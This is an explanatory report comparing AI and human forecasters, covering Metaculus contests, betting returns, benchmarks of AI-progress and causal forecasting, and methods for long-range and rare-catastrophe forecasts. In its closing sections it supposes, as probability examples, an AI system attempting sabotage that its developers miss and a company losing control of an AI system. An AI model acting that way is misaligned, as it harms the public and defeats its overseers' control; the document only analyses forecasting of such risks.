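Nobody outside these companies knows how much the leading systems rely on market prices, because the companies don't have to publish their prompts. Some anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard have forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on more than half of the questions. They may be copying the price, or they may have reached a similar forecast independently because the event was very unlikely.

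Good Judgment described a Financial Times backtest that examined this problem using the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the AI. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.0064. The Fed usually meets eight times a year, so the test covered too few decisions to show much on its own.

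### The next superforecaster round

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of yes or no. By early December, it had not published any results from that round.

If superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the institute can compare them directly, without relying on the chain of older models or a two-year-old human score. Metaculus already runs live contests of this kind. In the summer 2026 contest, its Pro forecasters finished very slightly ahead of the best AI systems, but chance could easily explain the difference (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

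A new round would also need to be large. By the rule of thumb used for the 31-question study, 200 questions would give a standard error of about 0.014, and reducing it to 0.005 would take 1,600 questions. Good Judgment warned that another one-off exercise would soon be out of date too. It proposed instead a permanent public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts over time, on questions that governments and companies choose.

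## Who forecasts better when AI systems and people answer the same questions live?

Metaculus has held live contests between its Pro forecasters and the best AI forecasters since 2024, and the Pros have come out ahead every time. They usually won easily until mid-2025, but in spring and summer 2026 their lead was small enough to be due to chance. Both sides answer the same questions at about the same time, so the contests avoid the main weaknesses of backtests and ForecastBench.

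### How Metaculus runs the contests

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a tournament, held every four months, in which developers enter their bots to compete for a $50,000 prize pool. The same program also ranks ordinary language models that all receive the same prompt. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later. One asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record.

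Ten Pros answered a random sample of 99 of these questions. They had three days for each and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of the three days, so they may sometimes have seen more recent news than a Pro who finished early.

Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so lucky scores in the selection gave the team no advantage in the contest. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

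### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities the bot team and the Pro team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros say 80% and the bots say 65%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.65 / 0.80), or about −21. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.35 / 0.20), or about +56, because the Pros were more confident in the wrong answer.

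An average score of −20.03 over many questions means the bots typically gave the actual outcome e^(−0.2003) ≈ 0.82 times the probability the Pros gave it, or about 18% less. An average of −1.25 means about 1% less. If the Pros gave the outcome 50%, bot teams with these scores would typically have given it about 41% and a little over 49%, respectively.

For numeric questions, a forecaster instead draws a curve over the possible values, such as gasoline prices, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. Metaculus adds a height of 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme scores, according to its *Scores FAQ*. These scores are therefore on a different scale, and because the season averages include them, the percentages above translate those averages only roughly.

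### From a clear lead to a near tie

Ben Wilson of Metaculus analyzed the two most recent seasons. The table shows the whole series from the bots' side:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
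| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots improved over the first four tournaments, although the results seem to show AI standing still or getting worse. Metaculus entered the same simple GPT-4o bot in all four. It finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, as better bots overtook it.

Metaculus suggested two reasons why this progress didn't narrow the gap. The Pros were learning to work as a team, and the 2025 tournaments added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which bots handled badly. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple choice.

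By spring 2026, the bots had caught up on all three question types and were slightly ahead on numeric questions, scoring +3.47. They scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice, which had only nine questions. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, warned against reading much into such small samples.

The overall spring result has a similar problem, with a confidence interval that runs from the bots giving the outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros to their giving it 2% more. The summer result looks closer to a tie but is less precise. Wilson reported a p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval of about −7 to 6 in the table. Even with spring's smaller variation between questions, measuring the gap to within one point either way would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons.

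The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but a forecaster can win most questions without being more accurate. Suppose the Pros say 95% and the bots say 90% about events that happen 93% of the time. The Pros gain 5 points on each event that happens and lose 69 on each one that doesn't, so they win 93% of the questions but end up almost exactly level with the bots. Something like this happened in spring, when many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros' wins.

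In July 2026, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as reporting that Pros had led in every contest "by a large margin". Metaculus had written this in the spring about four tournaments that ended in mid-2025, and didn't publish the much closer spring 2026 result until September. Good Judgment also said it had not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it called the sample small.

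### One bot against one person

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots as individuals. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine of them did, and the best two bots finished just ahead of the tenth Pro. That summer, only four Pros beat every bot, though Pros still took six of the top ten places. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but these results also show the bots catching up.

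In spring the bots were more competitive in teams than alone. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining forecasts probably helps the Pros less than the bots, because the Pros have already read one another's reasoning and the bots work separately.

The near tie is less impressive for anyone choosing a single AI forecaster, because the bot team exists only in Metaculus's calculations and consists of the best ten entries from a large field. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, meaning it gave the outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did.

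Both sides can draw on people and AI. Pros on the human team can use AI tools for research, although those Metaculus asked in 2025 said that learning to work together had helped them more than the tools had. Bot makers may change their bots during a season, so some of the bots' skill comes from their developers' judgment.

### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete as individuals. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems finished first, second and fifth when that Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won.

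Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. It beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. So a person can build a winning bot without a company, at least if they can rent access to a leading model.

The result is weaker evidence than the Pro contests, though, because a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, while another of the spring top ten, a Preseen bot, had dropped to 40th. All the questions resolve within about four months, so the Cup doesn't test forecasts over several years.

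The human entrants are also very mixed, and many answer a few questions and stop. In spring 2026, Metaculus's baseline bot finished 33rd out of about 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but it ranked 33rd of 54 when compared only with people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The people who stay are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they were competing for a share of only $5,000.

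The scoring may also favor machines. Points go to the entrants who are closest to the right answer for longest, so it helps to revise a forecast as soon as news arrives. A bot can check fifty questions every day for four months, which few people would do. In the Pro contests, Metaculus scores only the forecasts that stand when a question closes.

While the summer Cup was still running, Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future that such tournaments were "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He still concluded that AI forecasters were no longer easy to dismiss. The claim in Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people relied on both the Cup and ForecastBench. The Pro contests test this claim more directly, and their results so far support only "equal", with a margin of several points either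 way.

### Why trading profits are weak evidence

Some AI developers have made money by betting on their systems' forecasts. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi had grown 6% since June from an initial $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history.

Luck could explain some of this. Turning $35 into $1.94 million means multiplying it by about 55,000, and in a fair game no strategy has a better than 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. If 100,000 people tried, one or two would probably succeed. Most Kalshi users aren't trying, so skill is the more likely explanation here. But the public hears about the developer who made almost $2 million and not about the people who lost their money.

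Trading also takes different skills from forecasting. To make money, a trader only has to be more accurate than the market price, which on a small market may reflect the opinions of a few careless people. A person might spend hours finding one such market and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets every week, so it could earn far more than a Pro forecaster who is equally accurate or even slightly better. Preseen's developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already made the easy profits and others were now competing for the rest.

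In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI systems to forecast all 104 matches. Each system searched the web about a day before a match, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and bet up to $100 of pretend money at real odds. Profits therefore depend on the size of the bets as well as on the forecasts. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome a probability of one-third every time would score 0.667.

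| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | +3.7% |
| Betting odds, with $100 on every favorite | 0.4688 | +10.0% |

The two most accurate AI systems had almost identical scores, but one lost 18% of the money it bet and the other gained 10%. All four systems picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches and differed mostly in how they bet. Claude bet against the market's favorite 58% of the time and usually lost, whereas Grok rarely did. Betting $100 on every favorite, which takes no forecasting skill, would have earned about the same return as Grok, because favorites won slightly more often than the odds implied. A single tournament is too small a sample to show which system bets best, but it shows that profit can be a very poor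 measure of accuracy.

The Preseen developer's return is still evidence that AI can find prices that are wrong. To show that it forecasts better than people, he would need to publish every forecast, including those he didn't bet on, and compare them with good human forecasts made at the same time.

### How much better could AI get?

Some events are uncertain however much anyone knows about them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the resulting mistakes "irreducible error", and argue that human forecasters are already close to the limit it sets on accuracy. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

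The Brier score illustrates such a limit. If an event's true chance is p, a forecaster who knows p can expect a score of p(1 − p), and no forecaster can expect a lower one. For an event with a 70% chance, this minimum is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A person who says 60% can expect 0.22, because the 10-point error adds 0.1² = 0.01. If people's forecasts are within 10 percentage points of the true chance, a perfect AI forecaster would improve on their average score by at most 0.01.

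But the true chance in this calculation depends on what information is available. Suppose that, from public news, a group of elections all look 70% likely to go to the incumbent. A forecaster who also reads local polls might discover that half of the incumbents have a 90% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. The best possible score for the group falls from 0.21 to

½ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

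Narayanan and Kapoor are right only if the Pros already have most of the useful information about a question. If AI can find much more, it can reach a lower forecasting error than people can.

De Neufville gives examples of the extra information AI can find. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board for one Metaculus question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He argues that people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis. The system also has faults that developers may be able to fix, such as failing to read some web pages that people can read. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its AI data from behind paywalls, and that Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy.

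Past results give a reason to doubt that people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. The first superforecasters beat other volunteers by a wide margin on the same questions and with access to the same news, so at least some of the other volunteers' errors were avoidable. Nobody knows whether it is possible to beat the Pros by a similar margin.

The recent near ties fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since two forecasters at the limit of accuracy would get the same score. But forecasters who relied on the same sources would also get similar scores. In the World Cup test, each AI system's probabilities correlated at 0.97 or higher with those implied by the betting odds, and no system beat the odds.

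A better test is whether AI keeps improving after it matches the Pros. In July, Astral Codex Ten estimated from Metaculus's data that the best AI systems with scaffolds scored about 31, compared with 36 for the Pros, and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would catch up around the end of 2026 and be well ahead by mid-2027. The blog called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case" and expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

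The contests can't yet show whether AI progress is slowing. The bots improved by only about 1 point between spring and summer, with an uncertainty of about 3.6 points. That result is consistent with no progress, but also with steady progress of 0.9 points a month, which would add about 3.6 points over four months. Several more seasons might show whether the bots stay level with the Pros or pull ahead.

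Even a clear lead for the bots would only partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it was about geopolitics and Metaculus's questions also cover company results, sports and temperature records. AI may have more room to improve on some subjects than others. In July, Astral Codex Ten guessed that bots were very slightly better than the best people on finance questions and very slightly worse on everything else.

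### Superhuman at what?

People who call an AI forecaster "superhuman" may mean that it is more accurate than the best people, or that it is much faster and cheaper. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

Whether bots or people forecast more accurately also depends on which people are competing. A simple bot already beats most entrants in the Metaculus Cup, and the best bots beat some individual Pros. No bot team has yet beaten the Pro team, the strongest human opponent in any of these contests, so the bots aren't superhuman by that standard.

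AI systems forecast faster and more cheaply than people. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch needs about ten minutes and a few dollars, making it roughly a thousand times faster and cheaper. Someone reading about a new charity can ask an AI system how likely the charity is to succeed, a question nobody would hire a team of superforecasters to answer.

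Speed can also make forecasts more accurate in practice, because forecasts get worse as news arrives. Suppose a safety team wants to follow 200 questions about rival AI companies. Superforecasters might give better answers on the day they finish, but at $10,000 per question they would cost $2 million, and the team couldn't afford to repeat that every week. An AI forecaster could update every answer each morning for perhaps $1,000 a day. After a month, its forecasts might well be better than the superforecasters' old ones.

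The price of a forecast hardly matters for a single important decision. The company that was considering a $150 million delay to its hacking model could easily pay $10,000 for a forecast of whether a rival would release first. It could ask both the superforecasters and the AI. If their mistakes were different enough, the average of the two forecasts would be more accurate than either.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster who helps him improve his own predictions. He thinks human judgment still has an advantage on questions that take years to resolve, although good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

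## Can AI forecast the questions that matter for AGI safety?

The best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. But people working on AGI safety also need to know how fast AI will improve, whether a law or a delayed release would help, what could happen over several decades, and how likely a catastrophe is. AI forecasters have been clearly weak at predicting AI progress and the effects of policies. Researchers have hardly any outcomes for testing AI forecasts of very distant or very rare events.

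### How fast will AI improve?

Human forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

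| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Astral Codex Ten describes a more recent miss by top forecasters, who in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize for a solution.

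Forecasters don't underestimate every technology, though. In the same 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the misses on AI need an explanation other than a general tendency to underestimate technology.

Perhaps forecasters were unlucky just once. AI abilities tend to improve together, so one surprise can look like several. If the four results in the table had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' probabilities. If all four had a single cause, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of their forecasts. A 2.3% event is surprising, but it doesn't prove that a method is wrong. On this view, forecasters should expect their errors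 about AI to even out in later years.

Others suspect that base rates, the usual starting point for a forecast, mislead people about AI. AI has improved fairly steadily as companies trained models with more computing power and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Someone who trusted that trend would have expected unprecedented results.

The timing of the errors favors this second explanation. Forecasters gave the 5% for a Millennium Problem a year after the Olympiad result, when they already knew their earlier forecasts had been too low. Experts' long-range estimates have also kept shifting toward faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, compares two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform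 people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. One such shift could be a reasonable response to news, but forecasters who expect to move the date earlier again next year should already be using an earlier date.

Following the trend is also risky because the trend may end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that AI progress is levelling off or at most linear, although it offers this as an alternative view and not as a rebuttal. If progress did slow, forecasters who had just learned to follow the trend would greatly overestimate future progress.

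### Do AI forecasters make the same mistake?

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. For advances made after their training data ended, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average. GPT-5.4's median error was 6.5 months and GPT-4o's was 26 months. The models were also near chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time.

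The late dates are weaker evidence than they look, because the test included only advances that had already happened. Suppose ten advances look equally close, and five arrive in 2025 and five in 2029. A forecaster who says 2027 for all ten has no bias. But a test in early 2026 would include only the five that had arrived, and the forecaster would seem two years late on every one.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models about the future. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%, and they asked when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is only one question, and the first questions of this type to resolve will naturally be ones where the models guessed too late.

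People who saw the same evidence as GPT-4o correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, compared with 52.5% for the model. Some of them may have partly remembered the outcomes, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a leading AI forecaster with a good scaffold might close much of that gap.

Language models can also make the opposite mistake. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave models the early part of series whose growth was accelerating and might then collapse, such as simulated epidemics, American house prices up to 2005 and hyperinflations. At long range, the more capable models gave worse forecasts because they extended the growth further. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecast was about seven million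 times too high. On series that grew in a straight line before dropping, the more capable models were better, as usual.

Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. When they were told that the data were COVID-19 cases, the more capable models again forecast better than the less capable ones. Context made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could identify the crises when asked.

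AI progress might have the same shape, with rapid growth that could suddenly slow. An AI forecaster could therefore underestimate progress when it reasons from past events and overestimate it when it extends a trend. To test this, researchers would have to ask it about many AI milestones in advance, including some that may never happen, and count errors in both directions. They should also score a simple trend line on the same questions. In the 2022 tournament, trend lines beat individual forecasters across the 38 resolved questions, but so did assuming that nothing would change. The milestones would also need to cover several years and different subjects, such as chip supply, robotics and business use. Otherwise fifty questions might all depend on one trend and provide little more evidence than a single question.

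Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't seem to fix the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster then raises its probabilities on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Would a safety law reduce accidents?

A government could have a perfect forecast of AI progress and still not know how to respond. Like Coefficient Giving, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for making that decision.

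Suppose an AI forecaster considers whether a country will pass an AI safety law next year, and whether serious AI accidents will rise the year after. It gives the four combinations these probabilities:

| | Accidents rise | Accidents don't rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Law fails | 15% | 35% | 50% |

The chance that accidents rise is 50% (25/50) if the law passes and 30% (15/50) if it fails. An opponent of the law might conclude that it causes accidents.

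But a law that prevents accidents could produce exactly these numbers. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress leads to more accidents, and it also frightens politicians into passing the law:

| AI progress | Chance that the law passes | Chance that accidents rise with the law | Chance that accidents rise without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 20% |

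At either speed, the law lowers the chance of more accidents by 10 percentage points. It looks harmful in the first table because it usually passes when progress is fast. In the cases where it passes, progress is fast 80% of the time, so the chance that accidents rise is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. To isolate the law's effect, the forecaster has to keep the chance of fast progress at 50% in both cases:

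With the law: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Without the law: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

Statisticians write the ordinary conditional probability as P(accidents | law) and the causal one as P(accidents | do(law)). The "do" means that someone imposes the law whatever the circumstances.

The company deciding whether to delay its hacking model has the same problem. If it asks an AI forecaster how likely an attack is after a delay, the forecaster may assume that companies delay only unusually dangerous models and give a higher probability. That would make the delay look less useful than it is.

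The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that a forecaster can get closer to the causal answer by adding more variables, as the second table does with the speed of progress. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI. Someone still has to choose the right variables, because leaving out the speed of progress gives the wrong answer, and so does holding constant something that the law changes, such as how carefully companies test their models. At least one company already does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

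AI systems have had trouble even with ordinary conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on them than on plain questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. The experts expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in late 2026, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute was working on a better test.

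Testing conditional forecasts is slow because a forecast gets a score only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, 500 questions will produce only about 100 scores. Nobody can directly score a forecast of a law's causal effect, because a country either passes the law or doesn't, so we never see both outcomes.

### Replaying history in a game

Researchers can get around this by using a world that they can replay. Freeciv is a free strategy game in which civilizations settle land, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) saved games at turn 60 and gave language models a report on each position. They then changed one thing in the saved game and let the computer play on to see what happened. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold.

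All nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed world slightly better when told about the change. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the nine, did far worse. Its Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the prompt mentioned the new republic, and always forecasting 50% would have scored better. With an "if" clause that had no real content, its score was 0.165, so the conditional wording alone didn't cause the decline. The model apparently predicted effects from the republic that didn't occur. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and the tests are too small to rank models.

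Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger version with 475 game worlds and newer models. They made eleven kinds of change, and matched each one with a placebo, a change that should have almost no effect. To measure whether a model got the size of an effect right, they calculated

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If a change adds 10 points to a civilization's score and the model predicts 25, the model scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

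Ten of the eleven models beat chance at predicting whether a change would raise or lower a quantity. But when they could see every civilization, all eleven had negative scores for predicting the size of the effect, and nine scored below −0.3. They would have done better by always predicting no effect. The models overreacted to everything, including the placebos. Claude Opus 5, which had the best size score (−0.08), changed its forecasts about 88% as much for a placebo as for a real change.

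Being good at ordinary forecasting didn't guarantee that a model could predict the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 was the best model at predicting quantities when nobody interfered with the game, but it scored 0.16 on predicting the direction of effects, about half as much as Claude Opus 5. On this scale, 0 is chance and 0.92 is the estimated limit. Organizations that choose an AI forecaster by its rank on a general leaderboard could therefore get poor policy advice.

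GPT-5.6 Sol's score for effect size rose from −0.60 on its own to +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns. Much of the problem was therefore a lack of knowledge about how the game works rather than an inability to reason about causes. But nobody can write such a manual for AI policy, and real governments and companies adapt to a new law in ways that Freeciv's simple computer players don't.

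Randomized trials could test causal forecasts outside a game. If a regulator randomly chose which companies had to undergo a new safety inspection, AI forecasters could predict the difference in outcomes between the two groups before the results were known.

### Forecasts that take decades to resolve

A forecast about 2050 can't be scored until 2050, too late to help anyone decide whether to trust it. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

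The tournament gives little support for trusting long-range forecasts from people who do well on short-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity, so their track records couldn't settle whether the more worried or the less worried participants were right.

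In Freeciv, researchers can at least see how quickly accuracy declines. The nine models that Lee and colleagues compared had an average Brier score of 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer ranges, they did worse on average than always saying 50%, which would score 0.25. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and a turn in a game doesn't correspond to any number of years, but the result is a reason not to assume that short-term skill lasts.

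Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal test, in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, as the backtests showed. Researchers would probably have to train a new model only on old text, and it might forecast badly simply because there is much less old text to train on.

#### Checking forecasts against each other

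Researchers can find some errors without waiting for any outcome, because probabilities have to obey rules:

- The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
- The chances of all the possible outcomes, such as each candidate winning an election, must also add up to 100%.
- An event that includes another can't be less likely. For example, AGI by 2040 must be at least as likely as AGI by 2030.

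FiveThirtyNine gave a 35% chance of an Iranian nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance before 2040. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the period before 2040 includes the period before 2030. Whatever Iran did, at least one of the forecasts had to be wrong by 2.5 percentage points or more.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues measured such contradictions by how much a trader could earn from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 contract on each candidate for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues found that models with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

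Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to improve forecasts by making them more consistent with each other. For each ForecastBench question, they generated related questions and had GPT-5.1 forecast all of them. A smaller model trained for the task then read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised the forecasts together. This reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from comparing the arguments.

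Consistency alone doesn't make a forecast accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030 and 10% by 2040 is consistent, and so is one who says 50% and 80%. Consistency checks can expose careless forecasts of distant events, but they can't show which of two careful forecasts is more accurate. The gains in accuracy also came from questions that resolved within about two months, so it is unclear whether they would carry over to forecasts about 2040.

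#### Finding early signs

Another approach is to connect the distant question to questions that will resolve sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, to generate such questions about advanced AI, using a method it called conditional trees.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a 20% chance that by 2030 a company will lose control of an AI system for more than a week. If that happens, they would raise their forecast of a catastrophe to 30%, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to 5%. These forecasts are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

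In 2030, forecasters will learn whether the 20% was sensible and whether to raise or lower their estimates. But the 30% and the 5% will remain untested, and most of the argument about how dangerous AI is depends on them. An AI forecaster could produce thousands of these trees cheaply, which might show which early signs matter most if it handles conditional forecasts better than it did in 2025.

### Very rare catastrophes

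The Brier score's weakness on rare events is a serious problem for forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and a safety team needs to know whether its chance of happening this year is 0.1% or 1%. The expected damage is $100 million at 0.1% and $1 billion at 1%, so a $500 million safeguard is worth buying only if the chance is 1%.

If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect to lose

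(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

in Brier score. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.01 gap that ForecastBench would already struggle to detect.

Comparing how probable the observed outcomes are under each forecast works better, but not by much. Across 200 independent questions of this kind, the probability of seeing no events is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, if every chance was 0.1%, and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, if every chance was 1%. Seeing no events therefore favors the forecaster who said 0.1% by only about 6 to 1. It would take around 510 uneventful questions to reach 100 to 1.

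Luck could also reverse the result. Even if 0.1% is correct, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 events will happen. A single event would tip the evidence slightly towards the forecaster whose estimates were ten times too high. And 200 independent catastrophe questions would be hard to find, since many AI dangers depend on the same few companies and models.

One alternative is to divide the catastrophe into steps that happen often enough to test separately. If a disaster requires an AI system to attempt sabotage, its developers to miss the attempt and the damage to spread, and each step has a 10% chance given the steps before it, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. But errors in the estimates also multiply. If the true figure for each step is 20%, the chance of disaster is 0.8%, eight times the estimate.

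Simulations are another option, because researchers can run them until they have many examples of rare events. In the Freeciv games, Lee and colleagues asked models for a range of possible outcomes, including a low value that the real one should fall below only 10% of the time. For the money in a civilization's treasury 180 to 210 turns ahead, the real value fell below that low value about half the time, so the models badly underestimated the risk of bad outcomes.

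Scores on yes-or-no questions can hide this kind of failure. When Merrill and colleagues converted their models' long-range forecasts into yes-or-no ones, the more capable models looked better again. A model could therefore climb ForecastBench's yes-or-no leaderboard while getting worse at judging extreme outcomes. The questions about ranges that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to add would help detect this.

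### A treaty to slow AI

The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty slowing AI, with cryptographic checks on data center activity. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. These low estimates were bad news for him because his movement had recently put much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty.

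He discounted the forecasts because he thought the question was unlike those that AI forecasters are known to answer well, and because AI experts, including safety advocates, had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He admitted that it looked bad to urge people to trust AI forecasters and then reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

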